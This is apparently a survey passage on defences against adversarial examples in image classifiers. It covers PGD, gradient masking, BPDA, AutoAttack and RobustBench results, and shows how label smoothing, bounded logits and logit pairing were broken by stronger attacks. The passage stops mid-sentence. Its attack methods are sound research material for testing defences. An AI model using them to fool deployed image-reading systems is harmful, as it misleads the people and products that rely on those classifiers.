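# Using the structure of a neural network's outputs and internal features to resist adversarial attacks

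## What the output space is and how a defence is tested

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on labelled pictures. These networks do well on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the weights can make a change too small for anyone to notice that causes the network to return a wrong label, often with high confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported such pictures for deep networks, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a quick method for making them and a first attempt at training against them. The weakness remains despite thousands of papers on it.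 *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) showed that techniques more than ten years old are enough to mislead commercial image-reading models.

One family of defences uses the geometry of a classifier's outputs and internal values. A classifier turns a picture into internal values and then into one score per class, and the geometry of these values and scores includes their sizes, angles, distances and clusters. Designers have tried to impose a favourable geometry during training, to preserve it under attack, or to check it for signs that something is wrong. Most of the methods described below exist because it is hard to tell whether such a geometry makes a classifier harder to fool or only harder to test.

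Nearly all of this work uses small photographs, which have the advantage that everybody agrees on what counts as a success. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, contrasts the simple models and well-defined objectives of the early work with newer problems that are harder to define and evaluate.

### One picture through a classifier

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes. (CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes.) A photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10 enters the network as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three colour values for each pixel. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple non-linear step (usually setting negative values to zero) and passes the results on. The values inside the network are its features. The last layer but one produces the penultimate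 features, typically a vector h of a few hundred numbers, and from these the last layer computes one score for each class i:

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

Here w_i is the weight vector for class i and b_i is a constant. The scores are called logits. With ten classes, each picture produces ten logits, which together give a point in a ten-dimensional output space. The network chooses the class with the largest logit.

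A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose there are only three classes and the photograph gets a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for lorry. Softmax gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where y is the true class. For this photograph the loss is 0.143. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so the cat photograph has a margin of 2. A misclassified photograph has a negative margin.

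*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that shifting and scaling the logits have different effects. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the decision. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the decision. For example, doubling the logits to 10, 6 and 2 raises the cat's probability from 0.867 to 0.982. The network becomes more confident, but it still classifies the same pictures correctly.

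### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. In the usual white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence. The attacker may alter the picture within a perturbation budget ε, a cap on the size of the change in some norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the cap applies to each pixel value separately, and the usual CIFAR budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ2 norm, the cap applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the usual budget is 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An adversarial example is any valid picture within the budget that the network assigns to a class other than the true one.

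Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly with no attacker present. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their work. The attacker picks a random starting point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each pixel value then moves a small step α up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and any value that has left the budget goes back to the edge:

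x(t+1) = Proj( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss) )

The attacker repeats this tens or thousands of times.

Adversarial training builds the attack into learning. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look instead for weights that make the average of the worst loss small, the worst over all perturbations δ in the budget:

min over weights of the average of [ max over δ of Loss(x + δ, y) ]

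The trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights using the perturbed pictures and their original labels.

This works only if PGD comes close to the true maximum, which is not mathematically guaranteed because the loss has many separate peaks. In experiments, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures, and the runs for each picture ended at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later results support the conjecture. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and after years of stronger attacks the paper's entry on the public leaderboard is 44.04%.

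### Why distance between classes is not enough

If a network's classes lie far apart in output space, an attacker has to move the logits further to change the predicted class. Whether this makes the network harder to fool depends on how far a given change to the pixels moves the logits.

Suppose that the map from pixels to logits has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm. That means that a perturbation δ moves the logit vector by at most L·‖δ‖. Write Δ for the movement of the logits and m for the margin. Before a rival class i can overtake the true class y, the gap between their logits has to close, and that gap is at least m. The perturbation changes the gap by Δ_y − Δ_i. The cheapest way to close a gap is to lower one logit and raise the other by the same amount a. This closes 2a of gap and moves the logit vector a distance of √2·a, so a movement of length ‖Δ‖ can close at most √2·‖Δ‖.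 Whenever the decision changes, therefore,

m ≤ √2·‖Δ‖ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖

and no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L) can change the decision. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the result in this form.

Suppose the cat example has a margin of 2 and L is 10. The attacker has to lower "cat" by 1 and raise "dog" by 1, a movement of 1.414 in output space. Since the output moves at most ten units per unit of input, this takes a perturbation of length at least 0.141. Doubling every logit raises the margin to 4, but the same perturbation then moves the logits twice as far, so L becomes 20. This changes the reported confidence but leaves the minimum length at 4/(√2·20), which is still 0.141.

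Separation in output space protects a network only if sensitivity does not grow along with it. If a designer adds a training penalty for small margins, or for class centres that sit too close together, the network can reduce the penalty by enlarging the weights of its last layer, which also raises sensitivity. A small L is not enough by itself either, since a network that gives every picture the same logits has L = 0 but puts every picture in the same class.

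The inequality guarantees safety inside the radius, but larger perturbations may or may not change the network's answer. For an ordinary network the guarantee is very weak. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed it for a small network with no special training and got a median radius of 0.012, while an attack needed perturbations with a median length of 0.97, about eighty times larger. Most of this gap came from L. Nobody can compute the exact constant for a large network, and the upper bound they could compute was about forty times their estimate of the true value. Training that keeps L small narrows the gap a great deal. L also describes the worst sensitivity anywhere, and a network might be much less sensitive around real photographs than elsewhere. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out defences that shape the output space, but it shows that they would have to achieve more margin per unit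 of sensitivity near the pictures that matter.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

PGD follows gradients, so if a defence makes them vanish or point the wrong way, the attack finds no adversarial examples even when some lie well within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and the scale of the logits alone can cause it.

Multiply the cat's original logits by ten, to 50, 30 and 10. The cat's probability now differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the picture is

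(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i·∇z_i

and every coefficient in it is close to zero. Scale the logits up further and the computer rounds the whole gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. The decisions are the same as they were at 5, 3 and 1, and so are the adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, made PGD far more effective. An improved PGD using the original network's cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of test images correctly classified, so the defence seemed almost completely effective. Other attacks on the same network lowered this to 40.22%.

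To remove the effect of scale, they use a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. It is the negative of the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and after doubling the logits it is still −4/8 = −0.5. Shifting or rescaling the logits changes neither the loss nor the decision.

That loss is part of AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the ratio loss, aimed at up to nine rival classes in turn. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. The defence fails on a picture if any of the four attacks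 succeeds. The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any single attack. One network in their study kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% against the ratio attack.

The set of attacks was run on 49 published networks without random components, with no tuning to the individual defences. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and by more than thirty in 8.

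*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of masking that need other tools. If a defence contains a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding, the evaluator can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). This method runs the picture forward through the real defence but replaces that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence draws random numbers on every run, a single gradient is unreliable, so the evaluator averages over many draws. If the defence loops through a long computation, gradients can vanish or explode, and a change of variables may avoid the loop.

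They also list symptoms that should make a reader suspicious of a reported result: a single-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Another symptom is accuracy that stays above zero however large the perturbation budget grows, which cannot be right because an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the picture.

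### Two rounds of re-evaluation

These standards arose because published defences had failed against new attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two, adversarial training and a closely related method, held up.

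After this, designers began to test against adaptive attacks, which are built after a defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence was tested this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and, using only existing techniques, brought the accuracy of all thirteen well below what their papers had claimed. The original evaluators had often reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In other cases they maximised a loss that corresponded so poorly to misclassification that even a perfect optimiser would have failed to find adversarial examples. Most of the successful attacks were simpler than the ones that had failed, and used ordinary gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

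A defender has to show that no attack succeeds, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, especially if little effort went into it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need tuning to each defence by hand. Language models may change this. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can break such defences by themselves, a task it describes as hard but not intractable for the models of that time.

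### The public leaderboard

The RobustBench website ranks published defences under common rules. Its lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use the budgets above. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that the organisers exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that run an optimisation loop on each picture, because no standard attack tests these reliably. The organisers run AutoAttack on the rest themselves and list the resulting accuracy in one column. If any other attack lowers accuracy further, the lower figure goes in a second column, "best known robust accuracy", which determines the ranking.

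Both columns show upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing this share exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, and an attack can only show that it is no higher than some figure.

The table gives some entries under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, from copies of early April 2026.

| Entry | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
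|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, second place | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, sixteenth place | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, first place | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, second place | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The second-placed network would lead both RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists if they were based on AutoAttack alone, but attacks that used BPDA lowered its accuracy further. The sixteenth entry loses seven points when the evaluation includes a transfer attack, which computes perturbations on another network (here the one from which the entry was built) and tries them on the defended one. AutoAttack put another network, further down the CIFAR-10 list, at 18.50% accuracy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had left that network's accuracy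 more than ten points lower than the gradient attacks did, which is one of the symptoms described above. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from thirty random starts instead of one, the accuracy fell to 7.40%.

*VanillaBench* (2026), from July, counts 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100, the same as in April, and finds none on the CIFAR-10 list published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, names the same two leaders. The leader on each list is only the best of the networks submitted, and stronger ones may exist elsewhere.

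### What counts as a gain

A high place on the list does not show that a particular idea works, because larger networks and more training data also raise the score. The leading CIFAR-10 entry scores 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues, but it uses a larger network and far more training data, including 300 million synthetic images. If a defence adds some arrangement of the logits to a large, adversarially trained network and scores 65%, the network and the training may account for the entire score.

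The structure's contribution is the difference in robust accuracy between two networks, one with the structure and one without it. Both should have the same architecture, data and training, and each should face the strongest attack that anyone has adapted to it. The results should also include clean accuracy, since a designer can often trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

Thermometer encoding, a defence in the 2018 round, shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack used. It replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 80% with it, when adversarial training alone achieved about 50%. Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The encoding therefore provided no robustness by itself, and adding it to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy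 by about 20 points, probably because the network had trained against an attack too weak to find the adversarial examples that mattered. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues also found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Even a fair comparison with plain adversarial training favours a new defence. Both measured robust accuracies are upper bounds, but years of attacks have brought the figure for adversarial training close to its true value, while a new structure has usually been tested against only a few attacks, most of them run by its own designers. A gain of one or two points under AutoAttack could easily be due to that difference in testing alone.

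## Keeping the logits small: label smoothing and bounded scores

The idea of controlling the size of the logits goes back to a defence that made them enormous. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

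A high temperature evens out the probabilities. At T = 10, the cat photograph's 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 become 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269. Defensive distillation uses such softened probabilities as labels for a second network, trains it at the same temperature and then sets T back to 1 for use. On one of the networks tested, this cut the attack's success rate from about 95% to under 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked distilled networks and found an adversarial example for every picture they tried. A network trained at temperature T = 100 learns to produce logits about a hundred times larger than usual, because the softmax divides them by 100 during training. They measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the distilled network is run at T = 1, the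 logits are no longer scaled down, and the gradient that the attacker needs rounds to zero. An attacker can restore it by dividing the logits by the original T again, or by using a loss computed directly from the logits.

### What size does to an attack

As the previous section explained, large logits can leave PGD without a gradient while the decisions stay the same. They have to be very large, though. With logits of 10, 0 and 0, softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and with 100, 0 and 0 the figure is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The cross-entropy gradient can be rewritten as

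∇Loss = Σ_{i≠y} p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

so each wrong class pulls the picture towards itself with a weight equal to its probability. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so weights near 10⁻⁵ do it no harm. But 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to hold at full precision, and many processors store it as zero.

Very small logits can hinder the attack too. Suppose a network has ten classes, and one wrong class has a logit 10 higher than each of the other eight wrong classes. It holds more than 99.9% of the wrong classes' total weight, so the attack concentrates on it. Dividing every logit by 20 changes no decision, but it shrinks the lead to 0.5 and the class's share of the weight to 17%. The attack then pushes the picture towards all nine wrong classes at once, although it needs to reach only one.

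### Softer labels

Label smoothing achieves small logits without a temperature. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing with strength s asks for

1 − s for the true class, and s/(C − 1) for each of the others,

where C is the number of classes. Its inventors wanted to make networks less overconfident, and Warde-Farley and Goodfellow showed in 2016 that it could also serve as a cheap defence. With ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as the true class pulls further ahead, so no finite lead is ever large enough. With smoothed labels the loss is smallest when the true logit leads every other by

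log[(1 − s)(C − 1)/s]

For ten classes this is 4.39 at s = 0.1 and 1.10 at s = 0.75.

Several groups concluded that small logits might themselves make a network robust. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this hypothesis theoretically, assuming that a network can assign any logits to each training image. Under this assumption, minimizing ordinary cross-entropy drives some logits to infinity, and a network that does this for images of different classes has no finite Lipschitz constant. Label smoothing keeps the optimal logits finite, which is necessary for a finite Lipschitz constant.

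They concede that infinite logits also make the margin infinite, so the result does not prove that ordinary networks are vulnerable. The scaling argument in the previous section showed that smaller logits help only if sensitivity shrinks by more than the margin does. The theorem doesn't show that this happens, so the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from experiments.

Summers and Dinneen ran the most informative of these experiments in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), training an 18-layer network on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with smoothed labels. At s = 0.75 the logits covered a range of about 1.2, close to the 1.10 that the formula predicts, compared with about 20 without smoothing. Even s = 0.01 raised accuracy against a single-step attack from 6.1% to 38.3%. The table compares a smoothed network with an adversarially trained one at a budget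 of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's responses to random changes in the input.

| Attack | Label smoothing only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 86.9% | 75.8% |
| Single gradient step | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 7.2% | 45.2% |
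| SPSA (1,000 pictures) | 8.9% | 45.4% |

Running the attack for more than ten steps removes most of the smoothed network's apparent robustness but hardly affects the adversarially trained network. At ten steps, smoothing seems to nearly match adversarial training, with better clean accuracy and a fraction of the training time. Smoothing evidently slows the search for adversarial examples far more than it removes them. Summers and Dinneen drew the same conclusion but did not determine the mechanism. The nearly equal weights on the wrong classes may partly explain the effect.

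The effect also depends on the data. After twenty steps of PGD, networks trained with label smoothing kept 0.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on a set of photographed house numbers, while adversarially trained networks kept 23.6% and 38.0%. Mixup, which also softens labels by blending pairs of pictures and their labels, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against the single-step attack from 6.1% to 30.8%, but accuracy still fell to zero after ten steps of PGD.

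Smoothing did better against attackers who could not see the network. Summers and Dinneen computed ten-step perturbations on separately trained networks and transferred them to smoothed and ordinary networks. The smoothed network kept at least 66.7% accuracy whichever source they used, while an ordinary network fell as low as 26.8%. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered one of the smoothed network's results from 67.3% to 60.8%. Smoothing may therefore help where the weights are secret, but these results are not evidence of white-box robustness.

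They also tried logit control on top of adversarial training. Their strongest network combined light smoothing (s = 0.1), mixup and a term that pulls the logits of clean and perturbed images together. It kept 51.1% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, 5.9 points more than plain adversarial training. Under SPSA the gain was only 2.5 points (47.9% against 45.4%). They took this as a sign of some gradient masking that 1,000 steps of PGD had not exposed. Each SPSA figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the remaining gain is uncertain. Clean accuracy fell by 7.3 points, to 68.5%.

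### Bounding the scores directly

A designer can also cap the logits by placing a bounded function g between the last layer and the softmax. If the last layer outputs z, which Kanai and colleagues call pre-logits, the logits become γ·g(z) for some fixed γ. The obvious choice for g is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps every logit between −1 and 1 when γ = 1.

They found that capping the logits with tanh does not help. Because tanh is always increasing, training can always lower the loss a little by enlarging the pre-logits, and they prove that under their assumption the pre-logits that minimize the loss are infinite. The logits stay small, but the layers underneath are as unconstrained as before. Tanh also preserves order, so the class with the largest pre-logit always gets the largest logit, and the pre-logits alone determine the predicted class.

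One CIFAR-10 test compared networks trained with many strengths of label smoothing and other logit controls, using 100 steps of PGD at half the usual budget. Accuracy under attack was almost zero once the average length of the logit vector exceeded about seven. The tanh networks had short logit vectors but long pre-logit vectors and were still vulnerable, so small logits alone are not sufficient for robustness, even against this fairly simple attack.

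Their alternative, the bounded logit function or BLF, is

g(z) = 2[z·σ(z) + σ(z) − z·σ(z)²] − 1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function resembles tanh near zero, but it peaks at about 1.2 when z is about 2.4 and then falls slowly towards 1. Beyond that peak, a larger pre-logit makes the loss worse, so training stops pushing it higher. As the theory predicts, the largest pre-logits in the trained networks averaged about 2.4 whatever the value of γ. The bound also keeps reported confidence low. With ten classes and γ = 1, the highest probability the network can give is about 55%. When Kanai and colleagues made γ a trainable parameter, it grew and the robustness disappeared.

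The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer network at the full budget of 8/255. Auto-PGD is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. TRADES, included for comparison, is a variant of adversarial training that a later section covers.

| Training | SPSA | Square Attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
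| Ordinary + smoothing | 24.9% | 27.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary + BLF | 23.4% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 56.6% | 54.5% | 48.6% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial + smoothing | 56.6% | 55.6% | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial + BLF | 58.7% | 53.8% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| TRADES | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.6% | 49.9% |

Without adversarial training, every form of logit control has 0.0% accuracy under the targeted attack. This attack aims at one wrong class at a time and uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, so neither effect described above can hinder it. Kanai and colleagues used the Square Attack results to argue that controlling the logits does more than obscure gradients, since Square Attack doesn't use gradients. But the targeted attack found adversarial examples within the perturbation budget for practically every image, while Square Attack's 5,000 queries of random search failed to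 find one for nearly a third of the images on the BLF network.

They had also checked BLF for one particular kind of masking. The function slopes downward beyond its peak, which might send PGD in the wrong direction. They therefore computed perturbations with tanh in place of BLF and tested them on the original network. Below 10/255, these worked no better than the usual ones, so the downward slope was not why PGD failed. But they used only untargeted PGD, so the check could not reveal a weakness that appears only when the attacker picks a target.

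The evidence for the hypothesis is stronger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify than CIFAR-10. Under the targeted attack, an ordinary small network had 44.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7% with smoothing and 57.0% with BLF. Controlling the logits may therefore provide some real robustness on simple data.

With adversarial training, BLF raises accuracy under the targeted attack by 0.1 points on the 18-layer network and lowers it by 0.6 points on a wider one. Label smoothing raises it by 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. These gains are probably overstated, because for each attack the experimenters tried five settings of each method and trained only one network per setting, while the plain baseline had no setting to tune.

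A convolutional layer's operator norm is one measure of its sensitivity, because it bounds how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. In the adversarially trained 18-layer network, BLF lowered the average norm from 17.1 to 4.4. But accuracy under the targeted attack did not change, presumably because BLF also shrank the margins.

### Logit penalties since 2024

More recent work mostly keeps adversarial training and uses the logits to improve it. Yin and Ruan introduce Logit-Oriented Adversarial Training (LOAT) in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (CVPR 2024). They start from the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of a network's complexity, and derive a quantity that tracks how much worse adversarially trained networks generalise than ordinary ones. LOAT regularises the logits accordingly during training. They report that it improves several kinds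 of adversarial training, including TRADES, with little extra computation. LOAT aims for a better balance between clean and robust accuracy, so it does not depend on small logits being a defence by themselves.

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, March 2026) borrows the mathematics of quantum uncertainty to argue that a network cannot be both very sharp at its class boundaries and insensitive to small changes in the input. The defence fine-tunes an ordinary trained network on partly masked pictures. For each picture that the network gets wrong or classifies with very low confidence, it finds the pixels with the largest product of pixel value and gradient and replaces them with random noise. Masking alone gave an 18-layer network 77.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 1.28% against Auto-PGD with the ratio loss.

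To repair this they add a penalty on the variance of the logits around their own mean:

Var(z) = (1/C) Σ_k (z_k − z̄)²

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the penalty, but doubling every logit quadruples it, from 2.67 for the cat's logits of 5, 3 and 1 to 10.67 for 10, 6 and 2. They also add a consistency term, which pulls the network's output for a masked picture towards its output for a blank picture of the same average brightness. The next table shows the results at 8/255. Neither of their own methods uses adversarial training.

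| Network and method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, masking only | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, masking + both terms | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ViT-Tiny, masking + both terms | 71.24% | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |
| ViT-Tiny, TRADES | 71.95% | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |
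| EfficientNet-B0, masking + both terms | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 56.88% | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |

The claim to come close to TRADES is based on the ratio-loss column for ResNet-18, the 18-layer network, where the new method scores 43.29% and TRADES 42.27%. The new method also has 13 points more clean accuracy and trains in about a third of the time. But robust accuracy can be no higher than the lowest figure in a row, which for ResNet-18 is 36.92% for the new method and 42.27% for TRADES. The new method trails by wider margins on the other two networks. The TRADES baseline is also weak, since Kanai and colleagues measured 49.9% for TRADES on the same architecture with a targeted attack.

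The gap between the two cross-entropy attacks is another reason to doubt ResNet-18's robustness. Plain PGD leaves its accuracy at 62.71%, and better step sizes, with the same loss and budget, bring it down to 36.92%. For TRADES, the same change lowers accuracy by only 0.22 points. If a little tuning improves an attack this much, the attack has probably not found all the adversarial examples.

It is also doubtful that the variance penalty is responsible for the repair. Its weight on ResNet-18 is only 0.00005. Combined with cross-entropy alone, a penalty this weak would let the true logit grow until it exceeded the others by about 11, at a confidence of 99.99%. The consistency term is much stronger. If the blank picture gets equal probabilities for all ten classes, and the divergence runs from the blank picture's output to the masked picture's, the combined loss is smallest when the true class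 has a probability of 0.6, the same target as in label smoothing with s = 0.4. The reported runs use both terms together, so they cannot show which one matters.

Zhang and colleagues present the method as a test of their theory and explicitly do not claim a full AutoAttack evaluation. They measured robustness with 20-step PGD and with 20-step Auto-PGD on each of the two losses, whereas AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps. The supplement lists runs with Square Attack and with FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, but the table of results includes neither. The table also has no results for a 1,000-step attack like the one that exposed the weakness of label smoothing, an attack adapted to the method, or the targeted ratio attack that reduced every CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training to 0.0% accuracy in tests by Kanai and colleagues.

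## Making the logits of two inputs agree: adversarial logit pairing

Instead of limiting the size of the logits, a designer can ask that an attack should not move them. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from a gap in adversarial training. It teaches the network that a photograph of a cat and its attacked copy both belong to the class "cat", but nothing in the loss indicates that the copy resembles that particular photograph more than any other cat. They therefore added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits. If f(x) is the logit vector of a picture x, and x̃ is the attacked copy, the loss for one picture is

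Loss(x, y) + Loss(x̃, y) + λ·‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the clean and attacked pictures, and λ sets the strength of the pairing.

Suppose an attack changes the cat's logits from 5, 3 and 1 to 3, 4 and 1, so that the network answers "dog". The penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of logits, 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. Training can reduce it by making the network less sensitive to the perturbation, as intended, or by shrinking the logits. Halving all of them cuts the penalty to 1.25, but the network still answers "dog". The penalty also covers only the perturbation that the training attack finds, so a weak training attack leaves most directions unconstrained.

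### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They reported that no one had yet made adversarial training with PGD work at that scale. The attack budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR. The attacks were targeted, so each pushed the picture towards a wrong class chosen in advance. Researchers often prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted one can succeed just by changing the network's prediction from one dog breed to a similar breed. They measured accuracy as the share of attacked pictures that the network still classified correctly.

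The best earlier defence had an accuracy of 1.5% under attack, and adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures had 3.9%. Adding the pairing penalty raised this to 27.9%, with 72% accuracy on clean pictures. The accuracies under attack are the lowest from eight attacks, none of which took more than ten steps. The gains on easier data were much smaller, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on photographed house numbers.

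### Why random pairs seemed to help

Kannan and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of pairing each picture with its own attacked copy. In clean logit pairing, the network trains only on clean pictures, and the penalty applies to random pairs of them. The two pictures usually belong to different classes, so making their logits similar works against classification, and the pairs carry no information about perturbations. Yet on the house numbers this network scored 39.1% under a ten-step attack, not far below the 44.4% of adversarial training, with a small fraction of the computation.

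A little algebra shows what the penalty does. For two pictures drawn independently, with logit vectors z and z′, the average squared distance is

E‖z − z′‖² = 2·( E‖z‖² − ‖E z‖² )

This is twice the variance of the logits across the dataset, so the penalty pulls all logit vectors towards a common point. Kannan and colleagues similarly suspected that the network was learning to produce smaller logits. They tested this by penalising the length of the logit vector directly, a method they called logit squeezing. The variance penalty of Zhang and colleagues is closely related. On MNIST, logit squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Part of the accuracy from squeezing came from random noise added to the training images, which by itself raised accuracy from almost zero to about 25%.

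### Longer attacks

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered the network's accuracy substantially. They then ran their own standard PGD for up to 1,000 steps, keeping the budget of 16/255 and choosing target classes at random. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the pictures to their target classes. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

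To see why short attacks had failed, researchers plotted the loss on a plane around individual pictures, with one axis along the sign of the gradient and the other in a random direction. Around some pictures, the paired network's loss was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to increase this loss, but it still found adversarial examples, and with perturbations of up to 16/255 both networks had roughly 0% accuracy.

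Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the training objective differed from standard adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss on attacked pictures alone. The objective that Engstrom and colleagues analysed was

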